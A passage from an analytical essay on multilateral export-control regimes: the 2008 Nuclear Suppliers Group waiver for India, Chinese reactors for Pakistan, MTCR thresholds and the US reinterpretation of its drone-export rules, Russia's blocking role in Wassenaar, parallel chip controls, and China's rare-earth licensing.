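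By late that night four members were still holding out: Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan that they would be a problem as long as they stayed together, but "none of them wanted to be the last man standing". So American and Indian officials lobbied each government separately. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, telephoned foreign ministers throughout the meeting. China gave way first and New Zealand last. On 6 September the group adopted the waiver by consensus.

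China's part is harder to establish. Indian officials said the Chinese delegation raised no specific objection and only asked for time to consult Beijing. Lewis (2008), an American arms control researcher, thought China had worked behind the scenes to block the waiver. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, writes that China reportedly encouraged Austria and Ireland to resist, and that Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao before the last session. If these reports are right, China preferred to let smaller countries take the blame for blocking the waiver, and dropped its resistance when it could no longer do so.

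The consensus did not mean that members were convinced. A European diplomat told Varadarajan that several governments had been "leaned on at the highest levels", and another said that the decision was met with complete silence. Any of the objectors could have blocked the waiver, so their votes have some significance. But a small country will find it hard to use its veto alone when the United States has asked it not to.

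### What the waiver allowed

Members may sell items on the trigger list and the dual-use list to India for use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. They must tell one another about the nuclear sales they approve. All the other guidelines still apply, including restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

The waiver's text does not require members to stop trading if India tests a weapon. Any member can call a meeting, where the group can decide on a response. But the group works by consensus, which is how Austria was able to delay the waiver. A single supplier that wanted to keep selling to India could therefore block a joint cut-off.

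Several governments tried to make up for this with statements of their own. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan said that members should then end trade. These statements don't bind anyone else. American law is stricter than the waiver and requires US nuclear trade with India to stop after a test unless the president intervenes.

India also gained consultations with the group's chair about proposed changes to the guidelines, which other outsiders don't have. It can comment on rules before members adopt them, though it has no vote. Chairs could easily consult other countries that promise to follow the guidelines in the same way.

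But the waiver did not make India equal to the five nuclear-weapon states. The group's rules require India to accept IAEA inspection of any reactor it imports, but do not require this of Britain. The group restricted India further in 2011, when it made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing plants. Members were already discussing that condition in 2008, and the expectation that they would adopt it helped the Americans persuade the objectors that a special ban for India was unnecessary.

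### Was the waiver a good bargain?

Srivastava, who makes the strongest case for the waiver, argues that India would never give up its weapons and could not join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, so asking it to join was "a dead end". The old rule kept India's civilian reactors short of fuel and technology without getting it to disarm. Under the waiver, 14 of India's 22 power reactors would come under permanent inspection. India would also follow the same export rules as the suppliers, which matters because it can make centrifuges and could sell them to other countries.

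These gains are real but smaller than they look. Kimball (2008), a leading American critic of the deal, counts eight of the 14 reactors as additional, meaning the other six were already under inspection or due for it. Srivastava expected inspections to cover about 90 per cent of Indian facilities eventually, because all new power reactors would be civilian. But India's separation plan lets India decide which future reactors are civilian.

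The amount of weapons material India can still make without inspection is a better measure of the effect on weapons than the number of inspected reactors. India kept eight power reactors outside the arrangement, as well as the reactors it uses to make plutonium for bombs. Inspectors can confirm that the other 14 power reactors contribute nothing to the arsenal, but India had enough capacity to make weapons material without them.

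Kimball's main objection is that India had little uranium of its own, and importing fuel for its inspected reactors would let it save that uranium for weapons. Kimball expected Pakistan to respond by making more weapons. Both arsenals have grown, with India's rising from an estimated 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 to about 190 by early 2026. *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (Beijing Bulletin, 2026) attributes the latter figure to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

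Both increases fit Kimball's prediction, but India and Pakistan might have had the same arms race without the waiver. Even 190 warheads need little uranium compared with a fleet of power reactors, so a shortage would probably have reduced India's electricity supply long before it stopped the bomb programme. Nobody has shown that the waiver caused the build-up, though it may have made it easier.

India has kept the promises that are easiest to check. It has not tested a weapon since 1998, and its Additional Protocol came into force in 2014. The Arms Control Association regards that protocol as largely symbolic because the military sites remain closed to inspectors. The IAEA found that the Indian items it was inspecting in 2024 had stayed in peaceful use. On balance, the bargain modestly improved oversight and did limited direct harm.

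The harm to the rule itself may be greater. In 1992 the suppliers had told countries they could have weapons or foreign reactors but not both, and countries such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India was then allowed to buy foreign reactors while keeping its weapons. Any government weighing whether to stay outside the treaty, or to leave it, can now hope for similar terms if it waits long enough and becomes important enough.

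### China's reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan never received a waiver, but it has bought reactors from China. China relies on a clause that exempts "agreements or contracts" from the full-scope condition if a member made them before 3 April 1992 or, if the member joined later, before it joined.

China joined in 2004. By then it had built one reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, and a few weeks earlier it had signed the contract for a second. The clause plainly covers both. In 2010 it became clear that China would build two more there. China defended them as part of cooperation agreed with Pakistan before 2004, and pointed out that the IAEA would inspect them. American officials objected that China had not mentioned these reactors when it declared its existing commitments to the group. China built them anyway, then built two much larger ones near Karachi, and work on a fifth reactor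 at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

China's defence depends on what counts as an agreement. If a general promise to cooperate counts, a government could sign one just before joining the group and then sell reactors under it indefinitely. The clause would make more sense as a way to let companies finish work they had already contracted to do. The next paragraph of the guidelines also weakens China's case, because it commits suppliers to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of full-scope safeguards even under the old agreements. Selling more reactors twenty years later, with Pakistan's weapons facilities still closed to inspectors, is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

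Russia had used the same clause to build reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, under an agreement that the Soviet Union signed in 1988. In 2001 it also sent fuel to another Indian power station, at Tarapur, under an exception for supplies essential to the safe operation of a reactor, although nearly all the other members considered the shipment a breach of the guidelines.

In both the Indian and Pakistani cases, a great power wanted to sell reactors to a partner that had nuclear weapons and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. The new reactors in both countries are under IAEA safeguards, and the agency reported no diversion from inspected facilities in either country in 2024. But the United States asked the group to change the rule and got new promises from India in return, while China interpreted an existing clause in its own favour without asking anyone. The American approach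 was more open and brought some benefit to other countries. It also made the exception official, whereas most members can still say that they never approved China's sales.

### The membership bids

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. India could already buy most of what it wanted, but membership would let it help make the rules. As a member, India could also keep Pakistan out, because any member can block a decision.

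The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no fixed entry test, but its official history lists factors that members "should" consider. An applicant should be able to supply nuclear goods, follow the guidelines and enforce export controls by law. It should also belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to one of the regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, or to "an equivalent" agreement. India can meet all of these factors except the one on treaty membership.

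Indian officials cited France as a precedent, since it helped found the group in 1975 but did not join the treaty until 1992. China answered that France, as a founder, had never needed anyone's approval. Argentina and Brazil might be a better precedent, because they joined the group in 1994 and 1996, shortly before they joined the treaty. But both had already met the treaty's main purpose by opening all their nuclear material to inspectors, which India says it will not do.

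At their meeting in Seoul in June 2016, members decided only to continue discussing how states outside the treaty might take part, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports. China wanted them to agree on criteria for all such states before considering individual applicants. A Pakistani commentary, The News' *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, lists Switzerland and Austria among the other members that did not want to relent, and notes that the United States had less leverage than in 2008.

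That December Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and later became head of the IAEA, drafted criteria for admitting states outside the treaty. An applicant would make nine commitments, including to separate its civilian and military facilities, to have an Additional Protocol in force and not to test nuclear weapons. India could claim to have met most or all of them already, while Pakistan would have had much more to do. Grossi also suggested an understanding that a non-treaty state, once admitted, would not block another from joining. Critics said the draft turned India's existing policies into a general standard. Members never adopted it.

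Ten years after the applications, neither country is a member. The group's history, updated in the spring of 2026, still lists 48 participants and the same factors for admission. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its support for India during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026). But India can't join while China objects, even with support from other members.

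China's demand for general criteria is reasonable in itself, and buyers who complain of favouritism have long wanted them. China would be more convincing if it had asked for such criteria before selling reactors to Pakistan. Because it can also block agreement on the criteria, it can keep India waiting indefinitely without objecting to India specifically.

### Did India earn its exception?

India's and Pakistan's proliferation records help explain why India got a waiver and Pakistan did not. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, the best-known figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, admitted passing centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India had used foreign supplies for its own nuclear test, but nobody had shown that it ran a network like Khan's. Under any sensible criteria for nuclear trade, Khan's exports would weigh heavily against Pakistan, whichever country was friendlier to Washington.

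But India's record does not explain why the waiver came in 2008. The suppliers held a special meeting after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and reaffirmed their guidelines. Ten years later India still had its weapons, was still making material for more, and still refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the test ban. It had improved its export law, but its value to the United States had changed far more. Washington wanted a large democratic partner in Asia as China grew stronger, and foreign companies wanted to sell to India's growing power industry. When the waiver passed, the chief American negotiator, John Rood, praised it as a contribution to nonproliferation and stressed the "strategic partnership" with India.

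Friendship with the United States was not enough to win an exemption either. Israel was a closer friend than India, had not sold nuclear technology as Khan had, and had also stayed outside the treaty. In 2007 it suggested that the group trade with any outsider that met a list of general conditions. The group did not adopt the proposal, and American officials treated India as a unique case. Unlike India, Israel could offer neither a huge market nor a counterweight to China. The outcome fits Verdier's model, in which useful holdouts get separate deals.

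The conduct of the other great powers supports the same conclusion. The United States found grounds to exempt India from the rules, China to supply Pakistan, and Russia, years earlier, to supply India. None of them showed comparable flexibility towards a rival's partner. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others, which all had little to gain from India or Pakistan, argued most consistently from general principles, but they could delay India's waiver by only a few weeks.

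So alignment better explains why India got an exception, while India's conduct mostly affected the terms. Its record allowed members to accept the waiver without abandoning every standard. Because the objectors held out, the text mentions India's promises and keeps some restraint on the most dangerous sales. If the group had decided by criteria, it would have published them first and let Israel, and perhaps one day Pakistan, try to meet them.

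## Do the missile rules bind the states that wrote them?

MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* cover exports to "any destination", so an American company faces the same presumption of denial whether it wants to sell a large rocket to France or to Egypt. The missile regime has no clause like the one that frees Britain from full-scope safeguards, but members have found exemptions in American law and in the discretion that the guidelines leave to each exporting government.

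### The 500 kg and 300 km line

The regime's payload and range thresholds come from a US Defense Department working group that met in June 1983. Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, quoted in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, explains how the group chose them. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. For range, the group looked at Korea, the most compact region where it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. Hitting targets well beyond the front there from launchers well behind it would require a range of about 300 km.

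The test is how far a rocket could carry 500 kg, whatever load the buyer intends to put on it. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires governments reviewing an export to consider the "trade off" between range and payload, and the South African Government has published the same requirement in its official gazette. The trade-off exists because a lighter rocket reaches a higher speed on the same fuel.

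A hypothetical rocket weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 1,800 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2.2 km per second. Its final speed is the exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass before the burn to its mass afterwards. Its maximum range is roughly the square of that final speed divided by the acceleration of gravity (0.0098 km/s²). These formulas ignore air resistance, the speed lost to gravity during the burn and the curve of the Earth.

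| Payload | Mass before ÷ after burn | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,600 ÷ 1,800 = 2.0 | 1.52 km/s | about 237 km |
| 500 kg | 3,300 ÷ 1,500 = 2.2 | 1.73 km/s | about 307 km |

A seller could truthfully advertise this rocket as carrying 800 kg for 237 km. It is still a Category I item, because it flies more than 300 km with a 500 kg load. If officials looked only at the advertised figures, a buyer could order the rocket for a heavy load and then fit a lighter one.

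Category I also includes space launchers, cruise missiles and drones above the line, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages and guidance sets. The strong presumption of denial applies to all of them "regardless of their purpose", since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. A government may approve a sale on "rare occasions", and only if it gets binding promises from the buyer's government and itself takes responsibility for keeping the item to its stated use.

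Members may not sell factories for Category I items, because a factory can turn the buyer into another supplier. Category II covers the other items on the list, including drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load, and officials normally decide on these case by case. But the strong presumption of denial applies again if a government judges that a buyer wants any missile or listed part to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

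### Why Britain can buy Trident

The American supply of Trident missiles to Britain seems to fall under both presumptions. A Trident can carry several warheads for thousands of kilometres, which puts it far above the Category I threshold, and Britain buys it to deliver nuclear weapons.

The arrangement predates the regime. Washington agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles in 1963 and Tridents in the early 1980s, and CSIS notes that the regime's founders let existing missile cooperation under treaties continue. The guidelines don't mention Britain, but they leave each decision to "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The United States can therefore treat a Trident delivery as one of the rare occasions, and no other member can overrule it.

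A reasonable defence of the sales is that Britain already had nuclear weapons, so they create no new nuclear state. But that argument benefits only countries that already have the bomb. American policy on missile exports had the same bias from September 1993. Van Diepen explains in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the United States generally did not help other members' military missile programmes unless it had supported them before 1987. In practice, this limited its exports to the French and British strategic forces. Germany and Italy, founding members of the regime that had renounced nuclear weapons, could expect less help with long-range missiles than France and Britain.

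### What new members had to give up

The United States, Russia, Britain and France are all members, and the guidelines let them keep nuclear missiles that can cross an ocean.

From 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's overview of the regime, the United States required most new members to give up ballistic missiles above the 500 kg and 300 km line. Recognised nuclear-weapon states were exempt. This condition doesn't appear in the guidelines, which welcome "the adherence of all States". But members admit newcomers by consensus, so the United States could insist on it alone. Argentina and South Africa had both abandoned large rocket programmes by the time they joined.

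Washington made an exception for Ukraine, which kept its Scud missiles when it joined the regime in 1998. Ukraine had already sent the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia. It had also inherited one of the Soviet Union's main missile factories, which could have sold to almost anyone if Ukraine had stayed outside the regime. Letting Ukraine keep the Scuds was probably a small concession for bringing such a supplier under common rules.

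South Korea joined the regime in 2001, but it had accepted limits on its missiles in a 1979 understanding with Washington, which capped their range at 180 km and their payload at 500 kg. The two governments later raised the range limit to 300 km, the regime's threshold. In 2012 they raised it to 800 km with the same payload, and in 2021 they dropped the limits altogether. CSIS calls this a practical response to North Korea's missiles. Washington thus allowed an existing member to build missiles that it normally asked new members to renounce.

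India joined the missile regime in June 2016 and kept its nuclear missiles, which could fly thousands of kilometres, although it was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state. China, which was holding up India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had no vote on this bid because it doesn't belong to the missile regime. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, suggests that India may have joined partly because membership helps to legitimise a country's existing long-range missiles.

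Security needs explain part of this pattern. South Korea and India faced nuclear-armed neighbours, while Argentina and South Africa did not. In Verdier's model, countries under threat hold out for better terms. But many countries with dangerous neighbours never got an offer like India's. As with the nuclear waiver, India's growing value to Washington helps explain why its existing missiles were no obstacle.

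### Sanctions that stop at the club's door

Membership gives nobody a right to buy missile technology, but under American law it brings a different advantage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* dates the first explicit trade sanctions for missile proliferation to 1990, when Congress required the president to penalise American and foreign companies that traded improperly in items on the regime's list. Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, a foreign company is liable if it knowingly helps a country that is not an "MTCR adherent" acquire or build missiles. In some cases the president must ban imports of the company's products for at least two years.

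The law exempts a sale that an adherent's own laws authorise, unless the company obtained the approval by fraud. It also exempts sales to buyers in adherent countries, according to the text on FindLaw. Under the U.S. Code, adherents include every member of the regime and any country that applies the regime's standards under an international understanding with the United States.

Suppose a French company and a Pakistani company each sell the same guidance set to a missile programme in Egypt, with their own governments' permission. The exception covers the French company because France is a member, but the Pakistani company could lose its American market, even though both sales pose the same danger in Egypt.

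The protection is incomplete, because a separate provision deals with the president's authority over adherents. Still, companies outside the club have faced most of the risk of sanctions. In 1992, for example, the United States sanctioned India's space agency over rocket engines from Russia, when neither India nor Russia was a member.

The exception gives governments a reason to join and adopt export controls, and a member's licence at least shows that officials looked at the sale. It also keeps disagreements between members about a buyer from leading to American penalties. But Congress could have kept these benefits and still let a dangerous sale count against a member's company. Instead, the law normally accepts a member government's judgement but gives no weight to the same judgement by a non-member.

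### How the United States reread the drone rules

For three decades the regime restrained American sellers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists only France, Italy, Germany and Britain as having received Category I drones from the United States. According to press and expert reports, China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a member of the regime, have also exported such drones.

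In 2017 American officials began asking the other members to relax the rules by moving some slower drones into Category II, while leaving cruise missiles under the stricter rule. The talks went on for more than two years without agreement. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced on its own that it would treat selected drones that can't exceed 800 km per hour as Category II. According to WIC News' *US eases export rules on drone sales to allies*, the White House called this a use of "national discretion". Ford (2020) defended it for the State Department in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept the policy.

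Biden's own change, signed on 3 January 2025, covered missiles and space launchers as well as drones. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) promised more flexible case-by-case review for "certain partners with strong export control systems". It still ruled out exports of complete production facilities and kept a general policy against supporting Category I military missiles in countries outside the regime, but it allowed help for the space launchers of "select and vetted" partners. The administration did not release the full text of the guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025), and the fact sheet doesn't name the partners.

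In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further on drones when the State Department said it would review requests for them much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. The change opened the way for Saudi Arabia, a non-member, to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). This is a bigger step than the comparison with fighters suggests, because the guidelines exempt manned aircraft, while the annex lists drones by name.

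Later changes have mostly concerned civil drones. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let close partners receive certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones without an individual licence. A further rule in August removed the licence requirement for most sales of civil drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km. It kept the missile controls on any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, as Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* (2026) explains. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published that August, says that further reforms to American missile-export policy "may be appropriate" so that close allies can contribute more.

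### The case for updating the rules

Supporters of these changes argue that the regime was designed for conditions that no longer exist. CSIS notes that in 1987 the Scud was the only widely available complete missile above the regime's threshold, and a country developing ballistic missiles probably wanted a nuclear bomb. Many armies now use accurate missiles and drones with ordinary explosives. Iran and North Korea, which the regime once tried to keep from getting missiles, now supply missiles to Russia.

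Refusing to sell may also have helped competitors. The same paper argues that American restrictions encouraged drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China, which doesn't attach American-style conditions to its sales. Chip exporters make the same argument, but the evidence is stronger for drones because other countries were actually selling large ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that an American official told Reuters the new policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The technical argument for the change may still be right, but the commercial motive is a reason to ask whether the change would have come without the lost orders.

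A security argument also applies to missiles. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* argues that well-armed allies have less reason to seek nuclear weapons. Japan, Australia and the Netherlands have received American approval to buy Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* credits the reforms with helping. South Korea is a difficult case for this argument because it has been free to build any conventional missile since 2021, yet polls there still show support for nuclear weapons.

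Supporters can reasonably deny that the United States is breaking its word, because the guidelines set a presumption against export but leave the decision to each government. According to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, Washington had for decades been stricter than the text required, treating that presumption as a flat refusal even for close allies. On this view, the United States has given up a restriction that it had largely imposed on itself.

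### The case that the author is excusing itself

Van Diepen, a former senior State Department official for nonproliferation, accepts that the Biden administration could claim to follow the guidelines. The worry is that other governments can use the same discretion to help their own friends, including adversaries of the United States. American technology may also help partners build industries that compete with American companies.

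Space launchers show the problem best. Western governments have long objected to launchers in Iran and North Korea, arguing that a launcher is nearly the same machine as a ballistic missile. Under the January 2025 policy, the United States may help a trusted country outside the regime with a launcher but generally won't help it with a military missile. That distinction makes sense only if the buyer's intentions matter more than the hardware. Iran can then say that its launcher is peaceful too, and the dispute becomes about whom to trust.

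This criticism applies to some of the changes more than others. Any exporter could apply the 2020 speed limit to any buyer, and the limit has some technical basis, since experts widely regard faster vehicles as better for delivering weapons. Reports by RAND, an American research institute, have also played down the danger that buyers will turn drones into cruise missiles. If other members had agreed to the limit, it would have been an ordinary update. The way it was adopted is harder to defend, because the United States asked for the other members' consent, did not get it, and went ahead as if consent were unnecessary.

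The January 2025 policy comes closer to self-exemption. Requiring a strong export control system is fair, because it directly affects whether a missile will end up with someone else. But an outsider can't tell which countries qualify or how others could join them. Some reformers would favor allies more openly. In CSIS's call for reform, Tom Karako argues for a strong presumption of approval for close allies and continued controls on rivals. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and other named allies. Either change would base the rule on alliances rather than on how dangerous the exported system is.

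The ban on selling missile factories is the best evidence that the guidelines still constrain the United States. Karako regrets that Biden kept it, because it hinders efforts to help Japan and Australia make Tomahawks. A government that only wanted to favour its friends would have dropped this ban first. But the ban also protects American manufacturers from new competitors, so keeping it hurts Washington less than it hurts the allies who want the factories.

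The September 2025 change is the hardest to describe as an update because it sets aside the line itself for a class of weapons that the members chose to list. The United States could have tested its case by asking whether it would accept the same reading from Russia, which is also a member. If Russia treated its largest drones as fighter aircraft and sold them to a government the United States distrusts, American officials could still object to the buyer, but they could no longer say that the regime's rules forbid the sale.

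## Can a club hold together when rivals sit inside it?

Russia and the United States both belong to four of the five supplier clubs. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials have tried to keep dual-use goods out of Russian arms factories, yet Russia can still veto changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. The Western committee that preceded Wassenaar did not have this problem because the Soviet Union was its target.

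### COCOM, where one objection stopped a sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began in 1949 and closed in March 1994. By the end its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It met in Paris and kept three lists, for arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses.

If a French firm in 1975 wanted to sell a listed machine tool to a Soviet engine works, the French government had to ask the committee for an exception, and every other member had to agree. If the United States objected, France was expected to refuse the licence. An Italian firm could not take the order instead, because Italy would have needed the same unanimous consent. Governments could license less advanced versions of some items themselves and report the licences to the committee.

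COCOM members approved most requests for exceptions in the 1970s, and by the end of the decade the United States was making more requests than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington generally stopped agreeing to exceptions for the Soviet Union, which hurt American exporters as well as European ones. On sales to the Soviet bloc, then, members followed roughly the same rule they applied to one another.

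The committee had no inspectors. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped the Soviet Union large milling machines for making ship propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian arms firm Kongsberg. The licence application described a simpler machine that did not need the committee's approval. Punishment came mainly from the United States, where Congress banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years. That fits the cartel theorists' view that a great power has to enforce the rules.

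COCOM's treatment of China changed with China's alliances. In the 1950s members restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed. By the 1980s China had become Moscow's rival, and COCOM gave it easier terms than it gave the Soviet Union. From 1985 members could license 27 categories of goods to China, up to set technical limits, without asking the committee first. China was still a nuclear-armed communist state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Singh accused it of helping Pakistan build a bomb in those years. China's conduct did have some effect, because members stopped easing the terms after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

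### What Wassenaar members decide together

After the Cold War, COCOM's European members no longer wanted an American veto over their exports. Russia was now a possible partner and a large arms exporter, but was unlikely to join a club in which Washington could block its sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM, therefore had a wider membership and weaker rules. György Molnár, who heads its secretariat, told an arms trade conference that its 33 founders had created the first global body of its kind (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). Russia was one of those founders, but China has never joined.

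| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Soviet bloc and China | Build-ups of arms and dual-use goods anywhere |
| Changing the list | Unanimity | Consensus |
| Approving a sale of a listed item | Unanimity, with some exceptions | The exporting government alone |
| After one member refuses | Nobody sells | Another member may sell, but must sometimes report it |
| Russia | Target | Member |

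To add an item to the list, a member government submits a proposal with a technical description. Experts from the member states then meet in Vienna to discuss whether buyers can get the item outside the group, whether governments can control its export, whether they can describe it precisely, and whether another club already covers it. If nobody objects, the members adopt the change at their yearly plenary meeting, usually in early December. Each government must then change its own law.

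That last step can take most of a year. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's control list to match decisions that three clubs, including Wassenaar, had made in 2025. The Council and the European Parliament then had two months to review the new list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). At that pace, changes agreed at the end of 2026 will apply to European exporters in late 2027.

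Members report arms deliveries to outsiders every six months, in eight categories from battle tanks to small arms. For dual-use goods, they report refusals to export ordinary listed items in summary twice a year, and refusals to export more sensitive items individually within 60 days.

Suppose Germany refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a buyer in the Gulf, and Italy approves essentially the same sale a year later. Italy has broken no rule, but it must tell the other members within 60 days of issuing the licence. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for dual-use items, Italy would have had to consult Germany before approving a similar sale.

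A member government that refuses to sell machine tools to a Russian factory need not report the refusal, because Russia is also a member and governments report only refusals to destinations outside the group. The system therefore leaves out some of the refusals that Western governments now care about most.

### What Russia could block

Consensus becomes harder as a club grows, but a hostile member matters far more than size. Suppose, with invented figures, that each member has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. A proposal then passes 71 per cent of the time with 17 members (0.98 to the power of 17) and 43 per cent with 42. If one of those 42 members instead has a 90 per cent chance of objecting, the figure falls to about 4 per cent.

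In 2022 and 2023 members proposed controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking machines and other new technology. The Russian delegation objected, and the members agreed only on minor changes. Russia was under Western sanctions and wanted such goods itself, so it had an obvious interest in objecting. But a member can also object without a bad motive, and Russia could reasonably think that its partners were using a club for preventing arms build-ups to keep technology from Russia and China.

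The official statements give little idea of how serious the deadlock was. After the 2022 meeting, members reported only that work on the lists had "progressed" (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022)). Each year from 2023, when the most important proposals failed, to 2025, they said that the lists "were updated and improved" (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025)).

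The club survived, and its existing list still underlies the export laws of dozens of countries. Members could still agree on some changes in 2025, but they could not reliably add the technologies they were competing over.

### Matching rules outside the club

Governments that wanted the new controls began to adopt them separately. In 2023 Spain began requiring export licences for quantum computers with more than 34 qubits, the basic units of quantum computing, and sufficiently low error rates. Britain and Canada adopted similar controls in 2024. The governments had evidently agreed on the threshold beforehand, but they did not explain it, and some reporters were puzzled to find several countries using the same one.

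The United States followed in September 2024 with a rule on quantum computers, certain chipmaking machines, technology for the newest type of transistor, and some metal 3D printers. The rule required a licence for every destination, but a new exception let exporters ship an item without one to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on it. For other destinations, officials were to presume approval for close partners and denial for China.

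The United States had made this kind of offer before. In the 1980s it gave neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden easier access to American technology if their export controls resembled COCOM's. In 2022 it exempted countries from parts of its foreign-direct-product rules if they had similar sanctions on Russia.

An exception of this kind is easier to defend than a list of friendly countries, because a government knows what it must do to qualify and adopting export controls directly reduces the risk that goods will leak to someone else. However, BIS decides whether another country's controls are equivalent, and the first countries to qualify were all American allies.

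The most important parallel controls cover chipmaking machines. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding but never published its text. That July Japan began controlling 23 types of equipment, requiring exporters to get an individual licence for each sale except to 42 friendly countries and territories. From September 2023 the Netherlands required licences to export the Dutch company ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print chip patterns through a layer of water. Neither rule named China, but everyone involved understood that it was the main concern.

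Both countries gave up sales. In early 2024 China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales, though many were older models that the rules still allowed. This is some of the best evidence that suppliers can keep to common rules when refusing a buyer means losing large orders.

It is weaker evidence that they did so freely. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, American rules had already prevented ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron from selling advanced machines to Chinese customers. If the Dutch had done nothing, Washington could have kept deciding whether machines containing American parts could be exported. When the Netherlands extended its own licensing to two older ASML models in September 2024, exporters could apply for licenses in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch regained control over licensing their own product by adopting the rule the Americans wanted.

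The arrangement remains incomplete. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, July 2026) still urges the United States to win its partners' support for tighter controls on these machines. Washington has also gathered friendly states in Pax Silica, a group focused on the AI supply chain.

The EU has moved towards a common list. Its September 2026 update includes, according to The Brussels Times, commitments that EU states had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement in addition to the decisions all members took. The new entries include some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced lithography. The update describes the chips as having "one or more digital processing units", a phrase that also appears in the American entry for AI chips. At least some of the new entries probably come from the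 additional commitments, since Russia had blocked similar proposals.

These governments can act faster without Russia, but this leaves other countries somewhat worse off. Outsiders could at least read Wassenaar's founding documents to see how its members made decisions. With parallel controls, a few governments agree in private, and other countries learn the result when the national rules appear. South Africa and Mexico, both Wassenaar members, may find that a smaller group now makes the important decisions without them.

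### Rare earths from outside the clubs

China belongs to only two of the five clubs, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, so no supplier club restrains most of its exports. It also dominates sales of several materials that other countries need. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths. Exporters had to tell the Ministry of Commerce who would use the material and for what, and officials had up to 45 working days to decide. Shortages followed, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week in May.

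Western companies complained much as developing countries did at the United Nations. When the European Union's chamber of commerce in China published a report on the effect of the controls, the ministry answered that it promptly approved all compliant applications for civilian use, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group defends its own refusals in much the same way, and carmakers waiting for magnets are unlikely to find this answer more persuasive than Iran or Pakistan did.

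China went much further on 9 October 2025. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the new terms resembled the American rules on foreign goods with American parts or technology. China's rules would have required Beijing's permission to export a €1,000 German-made magnet of a listed type to a third country if it contained just €1 of controlled Chinese rare earths. The ordinary American threshold would have required Washington's permission only if controlled American parts made up more than €250 of the magnet's value.

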